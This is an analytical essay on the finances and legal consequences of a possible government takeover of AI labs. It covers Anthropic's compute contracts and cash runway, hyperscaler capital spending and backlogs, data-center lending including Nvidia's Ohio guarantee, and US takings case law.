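The first six rows add up to about $476 billion. The Journal's total was $450 billion, based on a draft prospectus with smaller figures for Google and Microsoft. With those figures, the six rows add up to $458 billion, close to the Journal's total. The last three rows add $306 billion to $331 billion, for a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. The New York Times also reached a figure of up to $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

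On November 2 Anthropic gave its own total as $895.4 billion. This leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments that have no fixed dollar amount, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. The excluded sum is close to the combined value of the estimated later chips and the AMD deal, so Anthropic probably left those two out. Without them, the contracts in the table total about $637 billion. That leaves roughly $258 billion for the increase in the Google contract, to $121.3 billion, and for agreements that Anthropic signed later or did not price individually in October.

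The November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Including payments without fixed amounts, Anthropic's expected spending exceeds $1 trillion, with some contracts running until 2045.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm, because it depends on conditions that suppliers still have to meet, such as finding finance or a building, or comes under contracts that someone has the right to end. This figure comes from AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor blog that cites another advisory firm. It is plausible, since SpaceXAI and the uncertain part of the Lambda contract alone account for $155 billion. Anthropic must pay the remaining $682 billion or so if its suppliers deliver. The firmest part is the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums,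 which are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes them even if it doesn't use the compute.

### How long the cash would last without customers

If Anthropic's revenue had stopped on September 30, 2026, the $131.8 billion it had in hand would have covered its commitments until around April 2028. Those commitments required $69.8 billion over the next 12 months and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. That leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months after the first year, or about $116 billion a year if the payments are even, so the money left after the first year would have covered about six months of the second.

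Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion from shares it sold privately to business partners. With that money, its cash would last longer, until about March 2029. If payments rise steadily instead of jumping after the first year, both dates move back by two or three months.

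Anthropic's operating expenses apart from compute were $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $5.3 billion of that was share-based pay, donations and other items that it leaves out of its adjusted results, so the rest was running at roughly $14 billion a year. The next table includes this $14 billion and adds milder cases, in which a takeover keeps the products but drives some customers away. It compares each case with October's revenue of $81 billion a year and assumes no growth afterwards.

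| Revenue kept | Cash held on September 30 | With the share sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Half | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Three-quarters | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| All, without growth | 3.6 years | Past 2030 |

Even in the bottom row, Anthropic eventually runs short of money, because it signed these contracts expecting revenue to keep growing quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early this year that being wrong by a single year about the rate of growth could bankrupt the company. The share sale has since made bankruptcy less likely.

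Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. Some large ones have agreed to minimum spending, but the others can use Claude less whenever they like. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models, brought in 48% of revenue, some of it from the same customers. A state-owned Anthropic would have to keep those customers while its payments to suppliers stayed fixed.

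The cost in the none-kept row is probably a little too high. About $2.7 billion of the first-half increase in costs was fees to partners who resell Claude, and these fees would end along with the sales. Anthropic could also cancel the SpaceXAI contracts, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are running, but it would then lose those chips for training. A $15 billion credit line and up to $77 billion of further convertible notes could make its cash last longer, if the lenders were still willing to lend to a company with no customers.

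A government that took over Anthropic would inherit its cash and its contracts. If it left the cash in the company, it could discontinue the products and still pay the existing bills for about two years without asking Congress for money. After that, it would need well over $100 billion a year for Anthropic alone.

The cash would also pay only for compute that Anthropic has already ordered. Its compute spending in the third quarter was 4.8 times that of a year earlier and equivalent to about $39 billion a year. The $69.8 billion due over the following year would be an increase of less than 80% from that rate. Growing at close to the recent pace would require new contracts, which Anthropic could not afford for long without revenue.

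### Moving the serving chips to training

Let *C* be a lab's total compute and *s* the share of it that serves customers. Training gets (1 − *s*)*C* while the products run and all of *C* once they stop. Its compute therefore grows by a factor of

*C* / ((1 − *s*)*C*) = 1/(1 − *s*).

Moving all the compute that serves customers to training would double training compute if customers use half of the total, and triple it if they use 67%. This can happen only once, since there would be no customer compute left to move.

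At Anthropic, *s* was much lower than either figure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, down from 44% a year earlier. Free use of Claude took at most another 7%. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took the remaining 66% or more. Ending only the paid products would have multiplied training compute by about 1.4, and ending free access too would have multiplied it by about 1.5.

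The share could have been higher by the third quarter. Anthropic buys short-term compute when customer demand exceeds its capacity. If all $5.0 billion of that compute went to serving customers and the rest was divided as before, serving took about 64% of spending. That is an extreme case, because Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them. Short-term chips also cost more, so their share of spending overstates their share of the computing. OpenAI's *s* is probably higher than Anthropic's first-half figure, since many people use ChatGPT without paying, but OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown.

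The next table applies the pooling formula from the first section to these shares. The third column shows how long compute would take to grow by the same amount if it tripled every year. The last column shows how long the gain would last if growth fell from tripling to doubling after a one-year delay.

| Serving share *s* | Training compute multiplied by | Equivalent growth | Time until the gain is lost |
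|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (Anthropic, paid use) | 1.4 | 3.4 months | 1.8 years |
| 34% (with free use) | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 2.0 | 7.6 months | 2.7 years |
| 67% | 3.0 | 12 months | 3.7 years |

These gains are for one lab, before any merging of several labs' chips. The gain for a single large training run would be smaller, because Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips spread over several suppliers, and engineers cannot easily combine all of them in one run. Much of the extra compute would therefore go to experiments and smaller runs, which can still speed up research.

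Someone would also have to pay for the freed chips. In the first half of 2026, ending Anthropic's products would have freed at most $3.0 billion of compute and ended $16.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic kept about $10.8 billion of that revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. This covered the $5.9 billion it spent on compute for training, research and internal use, and left money for staff and future chips. Anthropic would therefore have lost about $3.60 that it could spend on more compute for every dollar of compute that ending the products added to training.

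Labs have to buy compute well in advance, though. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and it links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Ending its products could therefore give a lab more training compute for about the first year and a half. After that, the lost revenue would start to reduce its compute, because the lab would have ordered fewer data centers.

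## What the hyperscalers' accounts show

A takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would not affect most of the cash that buys AI chips today, because it comes from advertising, online shopping, office software and many ordinary cloud customers. But the hyperscalers have started to spend more than those businesses bring in, and they are building much of their new capacity to fill orders from the two labs. Their spending in 2027 and 2028 is therefore more exposed to a takeover than their 2026 spending.

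### Record spending and its competing totals

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 (78.7 with leases) | −42.4 over twelve months | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 39.4 (45.2 with leases) | +18.6 | About 170, with leases |
| Meta | 34.9 | Negative | 135–145 |
| Oracle | Just under 30, by subtraction | Negative | Uses a different financial year |

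*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the first four companies' combined spending at more than $210 billion for the quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) gives a total of $230.4 billion, including Oracle but excluding finance leases, which let a company get equipment now and pay for it over several years. Subtracting the other four companies' cash spending from that total leaves just under $30 billion for Oracle, though the definitions don't match exactly.

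Leases and differences in financial years also explain most of the gap between annual totals. In July, the financial data company FactSet (2026) put five companies' combined cash spending at a little over $690 billion, based on each company's own financial year. Its figure for the same companies was close to $800 billion for calendar 2026, with leases and customers' prepayments included.

All of these totals include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's plan covers robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's capex, or about 65%.

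Every company that has discussed 2027 expects to spend more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion this quarter and to increase spending in the first half of 2027, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Oracle expects its capex to peak in the financial years ending in May 2027 and May 2028, then fall to a level it can fund itself. Fitzgerald thinks the other four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027 unless the AI market slows.

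Much of this spending would be hard to stop quickly. Alphabet has promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases and has another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not started. Amazon has planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That suggests the delay *d* in the pooling formula could be closer to two years than one. With a threefold pooling gain and growth that falls from tripling to doubling, a two-year delay would extend the pooled project's lead from 3.7 years to 4.7. But Amazon can change a plan more easily than Alphabet can break a contract, so two years is probably near the upper end.

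### Operating cash no longer covers the bill

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted growth curves to the five companies' quarterly capex and operating cash flow from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

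In that quarter the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence. Only Microsoft covered its own spending, and the other four fell about $50 billion short together. On Epoch's trends, spending would have exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year, so both ran short sooner than expected. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, since Alphabet also had to pay a European fine and buy inventory for its chip sales. Amazon takes in much of its cash in the fourth quarter, which could narrow the gap for a while.

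Outside investors now fill the gap. FactSet found that new debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in June. About $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, but selling shares for this purpose still saved the company cash. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its last financial year and plans to raise about $40 billion more in this one. Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible notes on December 1, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

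A takeover threat could affect the hyperscalers by deterring lenders and other investors, because four of the five can no longer pay for all their chips out of their own cash. If all outside funding stopped, those four would have to cut about $50 billion a quarter once their cash reserves ran out, or 22% of the five companies' capex. This figure doesn't subtract Microsoft's surplus, which would not pay for its rivals' chips. After the cut, the four could raise spending only as fast as their operating cash grew. Epoch estimates that AI chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the amount of new compute bought each year rises about 2.2-fold if spending grows 70% a year and 1.6-fold if it grows 23%.

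That is an extreme case. Four of the five companies have total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or less, so lenders would have little reason to refuse them. Oracle is much weaker. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) puts Oracle's capex at 174% of its operating cash flow in its last financial year, up from 47% four years earlier.

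Investors were already uneasy before any takeover. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November 2026 survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capex, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers also made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006. Total capex could still rise if one company cut its own, and fund managers don't set capex. But the survey suggests that 70% growth is a generous assumption for the years ahead, even without nationalization. If growth would have slowed anyway, a takeover would reduce compute by less than a comparison with the recent trend implies.

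### Where the hyperscalers' cash comes from

Anthropic's compute cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. Together that is about $22 billion, compared with about $199 billion of cash from the five hyperscalers' operations. Even if the two labs had paid all of it to the five, and the hyperscalers had spent nothing to provide the computing, the labs would have supplied only about 11% of that cash. The true share is smaller, because the labs also rent from other companies and the hyperscalers pay for power.

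How well each company could do without the labs depends on its other businesses. Microsoft could do so most easily. Its cloud service, Azure, brought in $33.2 billion of its $92.3 billion revenue, and much of the rest came from software that a takeover of OpenAI would not affect. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20% until 2030. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* puts this share at $10 billion for the quarter, which would imply that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion in three months. A fifth of OpenAI's reported first-quarter revenue would be about $1.1 billion, so the $10 billion probably includes other payments.

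Amazon depends more on its cloud. AWS earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). Stores and advertising earned the other $10.3 billion. Operating income understates the cash those businesses generate because it deducts depreciation, but they clearly could not support $220 billion of capex a year, so AWS's other customers would have to.

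Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026) reports that the stake was worth about $190 billion at the end of June, which is more than Amazon's operating cash flow over the past twelve months. Gains on the stake made up most of the $53.4 billion of non-operating income that Amazon (2026) reported for the second quarter. Amazon can't spend these gains on chips until it sells the shares or borrows against them. But a takeover that paid shareholders little would remove an asset Amazon could use to raise money just when it needs to.

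### The labs' share of the cloud backlog

A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. The two labs matter far more to backlog than to current cash.

Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). OpenAI committed to $250 billion of Azure services in October 2025, and Anthropic later committed to at least $44.9 billion, together equal to 44% of the backlog. Just before the OpenAI deal, the backlog was $392 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. It has since risen by $285 billion, not much more than OpenAI's commitment alone.

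AWS's backlog was $578 billion (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). OpenAI and Anthropic have contracts with Amazon worth $248 billion, or 43% of that. The $248 billion figure comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts contracts at their full signed value.

Oracle's contract with OpenAI, part of the Stargate data center project, is worth about $300 billion, more than four times Oracle's likely capex in 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is $121.3 billion, excluding any payments for later chips. Meta has no comparable cloud business, although in July it was reportedly planning one.

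The 43% and 44% shares are probably too high as a measure of what the labs have on order, because the contract totals include computing the labs have already used. But Microsoft's backlog also includes office software, so the labs' share of Azure's backlog alone would be larger.

Backlog also exaggerates the labs' share of the business, because most other customers commit less far ahead. Amazon's $248 billion is spread over roughly eight to ten years. That is about $28 billion a year, or 15% of AWS's current annual revenue of $184 billion. Amazon also receives the money only as it delivers the capacity, as is the case for all three of Anthropic's largest cloud contracts (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

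Some evidence suggests that other customers could take up the capacity if a state-owned lab stopped ordering. AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 is already booked (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*), and Microsoft's finance chief says demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models rose tenfold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

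But the labs themselves made some of those bookings, and many of the other customers are buying the labs' models. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, including Claude, grew almost sevenfold in a year. Customers who use Claude could stay if the state kept it running, but would otherwise need a substitute. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, which would make switching easier, though he has an interest in saying so because Amazon sells all of them.

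### How much of the world's AI compute the labs use

Backlogs measure future orders at a few companies. For chips already in use, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

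Epoch measured compute in units of Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity the company had published. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but some were not yet installed, so between 12 million and 16 million were running. The three labs therefore had 20% to 30% of the running total. The chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers might add another 5%, and the labs inside Google and Meta roughly 15%.

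Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The three labs' share varies by about a third across the range for installed chips alone, and the figures for Google and Meta rest on a rough guess that each lab gets about half of its parent's compute. The estimates are also almost a year old, and the labs have grown quickly since.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15% to 20% of the world's compute. Epoch expected their compute to roughly quadruple in 2026 while the world's tripled. At those rates, the two labs would take 23% to 30% of all the compute added in the year. For example, if they started with 20 of the world's 100 units, they would add 60 of the 200 new ones. The rest of the world's compute would still grow about 2.8-fold. Losing the two labs' growth for a year would therefore slow the world's total growth from threefold to about 2.5-fold.

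Epoch calculates that two labs with 20% of the world's compute today would have about 80% within five years if they kept outgrowing everyone else at the same pace. A government takeover in 2026 would disturb a minority of the market, but one in 2030 could disturb most of it. Epoch doubts the labs could still be growing that fast by then, because total AI capex would have to more than double every year.

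### Google and Meta pay for their own labs

A state that took over OpenAI would also get its customers. If it took over Google DeepMind, it would get the researchers and models, but the advertising money that funds the lab would stay with Alphabet. The state would have to find a new source of funds, and Alphabet would lose a reason to buy chips.

Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves both business customers using its Gemini models and outside companies renting compute. The other half goes to DeepMind and to older uses such as recommendations. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's share is slightly under half of the total if it includes business customers' use of Gemini. Estimates from mid-2025 put about half of Meta's compute in frontier AI and half in the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta has since moved more toward frontier AI, so that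 share is probably now above half.

Alphabet and Meta could rent out some of the freed chips. Alphabet has outside cloud customers who want them, and Meta reportedly plans to sell spare capacity. Both could also buy fewer chips and return the money to shareholders. Managers have a reason to do so, because each company's share price fell after it reported negative free cash flow this autumn.

### How much capex each form would expose

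Capex counts as exposed here if a takeover would give the company a reason to reconsider it. Companies would still spend some of that money to serve other customers, so the ranges below are upper limits on the loss.

The labs account for an estimated $140 billion to $240 billion of the hyperscalers' planned 2026 spending, or 17% to 30% of a total of about $800 billion. That total combines the midpoints for the first four companies with about $70 billion for Oracle, whose latest quarter suggests that its share may be higher. The estimate counts $413 billion as spending for cloud customers, made up of about $143 billion of Amazon's spending, based on AWS's 65% share, about $100 billion of Alphabet's, which is half, and all $170 billion of Microsoft's. The Microsoft figure is too high because some of that spending serves Microsoft's own products. The labs' part of the $413 billion is between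 25%, roughly their share of new compute worldwide, and 43%, their share of AWS's backlog. The estimate also includes half to nine-tenths of Oracle's spending.

Epoch estimates that the chips cloud providers use to run the labs' models for their own customers add about a quarter to this figure. Nationalizing DeepMind and Meta's lab as well would add about $165 billion. The table rounds the results to the nearest 5%.

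| Form of state involvement | OpenAI and Anthropic only | Google's and Meta's labs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Takeover with products kept | 0–30% | 20–50% |
| Takeover with products ended | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Takeover including data centers | 40–90% | 60–90% |
| State direction without ownership | 0–40% | 0–60% |

A minority stake does not change any cloud contracts, so the 5% allows for lenders who see it as a first step toward fuller state control. If the state kept the products and paid the bills, the hyperscalers could gain a safer customer and lose nothing, so the second row starts at zero for the independent labs. It starts at 20% for Google and Meta because their advertising money would no longer support the labs.

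Ending the labs' products would leave the cloud companies with contracts that public money might honor, but with no customer revenue to justify the next order. Seizing data centers would put almost all capex at risk except spending on Amazon's warehouses and other non-cloud projects, since any owner could fear its buildings were next. The low end of that estimate assumes investors believe the state will seize only sites built for the labs, such as Amazon's Rainier campus, which serves Anthropic. State direction of the labs has the widest range of possible effects. An order like the one that stopped two of Anthropic's models for 18 days would barely affect capex, but a lasting ban on new releases could do nearly as much damage as ending the products.

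If the hyperscalers permanently lost 20% of their capex and the rest kept growing at 70% a year, they would reach any given level of spending about five months late. A 40% loss would delay them by almost a year, and a 60% loss by about 21 months. These estimates hold only if investors keep funding the remaining projects. If investors pulled back as well, capex growth would fall toward 23% a year, the rate at which operating cash has been growing, and the delay would lengthen every year.

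## What loan contracts and court rulings say lenders and owners would recover

The hyperscalers will also lease many data centers that other companies own and build, usually with money borrowed from private credit. FactSet found that the five companies had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments, mostly for data centers, that did not yet count as debt on their balance sheets. After a takeover, the share *ρ* that the private credit lenders recover would depend on their contracts and on what American courts make the government pay for.

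### A company that owns one data center

To build a data center, a developer usually sets up a new company that owns only that site. The developer puts in some of the money and the new company borrows the rest. The new company signs a long lease with a tenant, pledges the building and the lease to its lender, and repays the loan from the rent. If the rent stops, the lender can take over the site and look for another tenant, but it usually has no claim on the developer's other property. The tenant reports no loan, and the lease appears on its balance sheet only when the lease begins.

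Chips can secure a loan in the same way. In 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar, with chips and customer contracts as the main security. Bond investors also hold some data center debt. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, funds run by Blue Owl took 80% of the company that owns the site, and the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of that company's roughly $27 billion of debt.

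Nobody publishes a full total. The $820 billion counts future rent, which also has to cover upkeep and the owner's profit, so the debt behind those buildings is smaller. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. Nvidia has signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. According to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, Nvidia's chief executive said the company could guarantee up to $125 billion of it.

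Many of these lenders rely on payments from a hyperscaler rather than directly from the lab. Oracle has committed to leases of 15 to 19 years, totaling almost three times its planned capex for the current financial year. Its contract with OpenAI reportedly lasts about five years. If a state-owned OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe its landlords, who would lose money only if Oracle failed as well. Oracle's credit rating, one notch above junk, is therefore a better guide to their risk than OpenAI's finances.

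### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's guarantee

SB Energy, the landlord in Pike County, Ohio, has no hyperscaler to rely on. The developer, backed by SoftBank and OpenAI, will build, own and operate a campus on a former uranium enrichment site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia's August 2026 press release. The contracted capacity is about 8 gigawatts, which Cape Fear Advisors expects to arrive in phases from 2028 through 2032 (*Route 23, Ohio*, 2026).

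OpenAI does not have the credit rating to support borrowing on that scale. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that frontier labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support, so Nvidia is backing them with its own. Nvidia's quarterly report, filed on August 26 (Nvidia, 2026), confirms guarantees of up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts and includes the form of the contract. The landlord agreed to sign the lease only if Nvidia signed the guarantee. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing roughly $250 billion.

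Nvidia can become responsible if OpenAI's leasing company becomes insolvent, or if it stops paying and the landlord decides to end the lease. Nvidia can then take over the lease, have the landlord find a new tenant, have the site sold, let the lease end, or pay the running costs for up to a year while it decides. If a new tenant or buyer brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia covers the shortfall, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*. Nvidia blacked out the exact formula and the schedule of minimum values.

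The guarantee comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt and covers parts of the cost of buildings, power and transmission, but not the chips. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion, and somebody will have to finance the chips separately. The guarantee therefore protects the long-lived assets, where a threat of takeover adds most to the cost of investing.

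OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that this repayment would come due only after OpenAI had already failed to pay. It also argues that a new tenant would be hardest to find then, and that nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for a campus of this kind. Nvidia replies that its chips suit many customers. Elon Musk, whose company rents out compute, wrote in November that prices were rising for large connected blocks of compute and falling for small ones, which would help a landlord with a large site.

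Nvidia can probably afford the guarantee. It generated $74.4 billion of cash from operations in the first half of its financial year, and it held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July. But it expects OpenAI to buy roughly $600 billion of its equipment through 2030 if the Ohio site grows to its full size. A takeover that ended OpenAI's products could cut Nvidia's sales and force it to pay on the guarantee in the same year.

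Public bodies are already involved in the project. The Department of Energy leases the federal land to SB Energy's affiliate, according to Banyan Hill. Another $33 billion for gas power plants on the site came through the trade deal with Japan, though an Energy Department official told a local station that no public dollars are involved (WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). Draft terms Pike County (2026) published in November would exempt the buildings from property tax for 15 years in exchange for $1.5 billion of payments. About $1.4 billion of that depends on the buildings operating, so local schools would also lose money if construction stopped early.

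### How the lease would respond to a takeover

Many loans and leases have a change-of-control clause, which lets the lender or landlord demand repayment or end the contract when the borrower or tenant gets a new owner. Nvidia has not published the Ohio lease, and it blacked out three of the events that can end its guarantee. A change of owner is not one of the two events that require Nvidia to pay.

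A minority government stake would not change who controls OpenAI or affect the rent. If the government took over OpenAI and kept its products, the rent would probably continue and lenders could gain. Nvidia's guarantee ends if OpenAI reaches a satisfactory credit rating. If Washington formally guaranteed OpenAI's debts, the lender would lose Nvidia's guarantee and gain a stronger one from the Treasury. If Washington bought the shares without guaranteeing the debts, the government would not have to pay them, and lenders would still want Nvidia's guarantee.

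If a state-owned OpenAI ended its products and stopped paying its lease, Nvidia would owe the shortfall, so a government decision could cost Nvidia's shareholders up to $105 billion. But Nvidia's guarantee also ends if the tenant ends the lease in a way the lease allows. If the lease lets OpenAI leave early, it could do so, and the lender would then receive only whatever exit payment the lease requires.

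Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and the first of the nine phases should be ready in 2028. Nvidia's form mentions a payment for leases that end before a building is ready, but not the amount. After a takeover in 2027, lenders would therefore be left with half-finished buildings and much less than $105 billion of protection.

If the government took the data center too, the lender's recovery would depend on the court award for the site rather than on the tenant. State direction would affect the loan only if it cut the tenant's income long enough to cause a default.

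### Whether the state can take a lab, and what it must pay

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress, and the companies got their mills back. A takeover of the labs would probably need a new law too. That requirement lowers the hazard *h* while Congress is divided and gives investors some warning. It protects them much less from state direction, because presidents can give orders under export-control and defense-production laws that Congress has already passed.

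Courts normally set the just compensation that the Constitution requires at market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This measures the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Under the efficient rule in the economic theory, compensation should instead equal the value that survives in the state's hands. If the state took a lab's shares intending to shut down its products, it would still have to pay for the lab as a working business, because the share price includes the profits that buyers expect.

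The state would pay less if it could take a lab's equipment without taking over its business. During the First World War, the Army took land in Maryland where a canning company grew its corn. The company was paid for the land but got nothing for the business it could no longer run, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 1925. But in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Court allowed an owner to recover more. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha in 1942 and run it for more than three years, and the lower courts awarded the owner rent and the cost of wear on the machinery. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the company could also claim compensation for the customers it lost, because the Army had kept operating the plant as a laundry and left the company no way to serve them.

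A government that took over a lab and kept selling its models would be in a similar position to the Army in *Kimball*, the Omaha case, and would probably owe the owners for the customer base. If it took only the chips, to do a training run, it would argue that its position was closer to the Army's in the Maryland case. Owners would reply that chips are so scarce that they could not move the business elsewhere. *Kimball* concerned a temporary taking, so the outcome is uncertain.

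The government can also lower the price of property before it takes it. In 1944 the War Department took about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company that wanted 22 cents a pound. The Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the wartime price ceiling of 6.63 cents was enough compensation. A government that first capped the price of computing, or kept a lab's best models off the market, might later pay compensation based on the reduced value.

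Owners also recover little if their company is already failing. The government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008 in exchange for an $85 billion rescue loan, and a large shareholder sued. In 2015 a trial judge found the terms illegal but awarded nothing, reasoning that the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court dismissed the claim in 2017 because the shareholder had no right to bring it. The owners of a lab that ran out of money and accepted a rescue could likewise recover nothing.

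About six years passed between the shareholder's suit and the appeals court's ruling, and a similar delay could cost investors money even though courts add interest. If an award arrived six years late with 4% interest, and investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, it would be worth only 71 cents on the dollar. The Treasury pays owners who win from a standing fund, so a later Congress does not have to vote for the money. Congress could avoid most of the loss from delay by paying in cash or bonds on the day of the takeover.

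Courts rarely treat taxes as takings that require compensation, so if Senator Sanders's 50% levy survived the legal challenges it would face, existing shareholders would keep half and recover nothing for the rest. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would need a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to abandon a long line of decisions.

### When the state breaks a contract without taking it

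Compensation at market value protects people who own things, but much of the AI industry's wealth consists of promises to buy or supply computing, which courts protect less well.

In 1917 Omnia Commercial had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at below the market price. Before any deliveries, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would produce in 1918 and told the company not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia sued for its lost profit. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that a contract is property, but wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." It ruled that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so Omnia recovered nothing.

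If the government requisitioned Amazon's data centers, Amazon would get their market value. Anthropic, which has contracted for at least $110 billion of Amazon's computing, would not owe Amazon for capacity it did not receive. But like Omnia, it would have no claim against the government for the revenue it lost. If the government acted under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could not recover the loss from Amazon either, because the Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey an order.

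A tenant with rights in a particular property is more likely to be compensated. During the same war, the government requisitioned the power of a canal company at Niagara Falls, which cut off the water to a paper mill that leased the right to draw it from the canal. In 1931 the Supreme Court awarded the mill compensation because the government had taken the water the mill had a right to use. OpenAI's lease on identified buildings in Ohio looks more like the mill's right, while a contract for computing from a cloud company's general pool looks more like Omnia's contract.

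If the state takes over a cloud company's customer, whether it takes shares or assets could matter more to the cloud company than the price the state pays. Oracle's $300 billion contract is with OpenAI. If the government bought OpenAI's shares, the company would still exist and still owe Oracle the money. But if the government took the models and offered the researchers jobs, Oracle would have a claim on an empty company that could not pay. The government would argue, as in *Omnia*, that it had never taken Oracle's contract.

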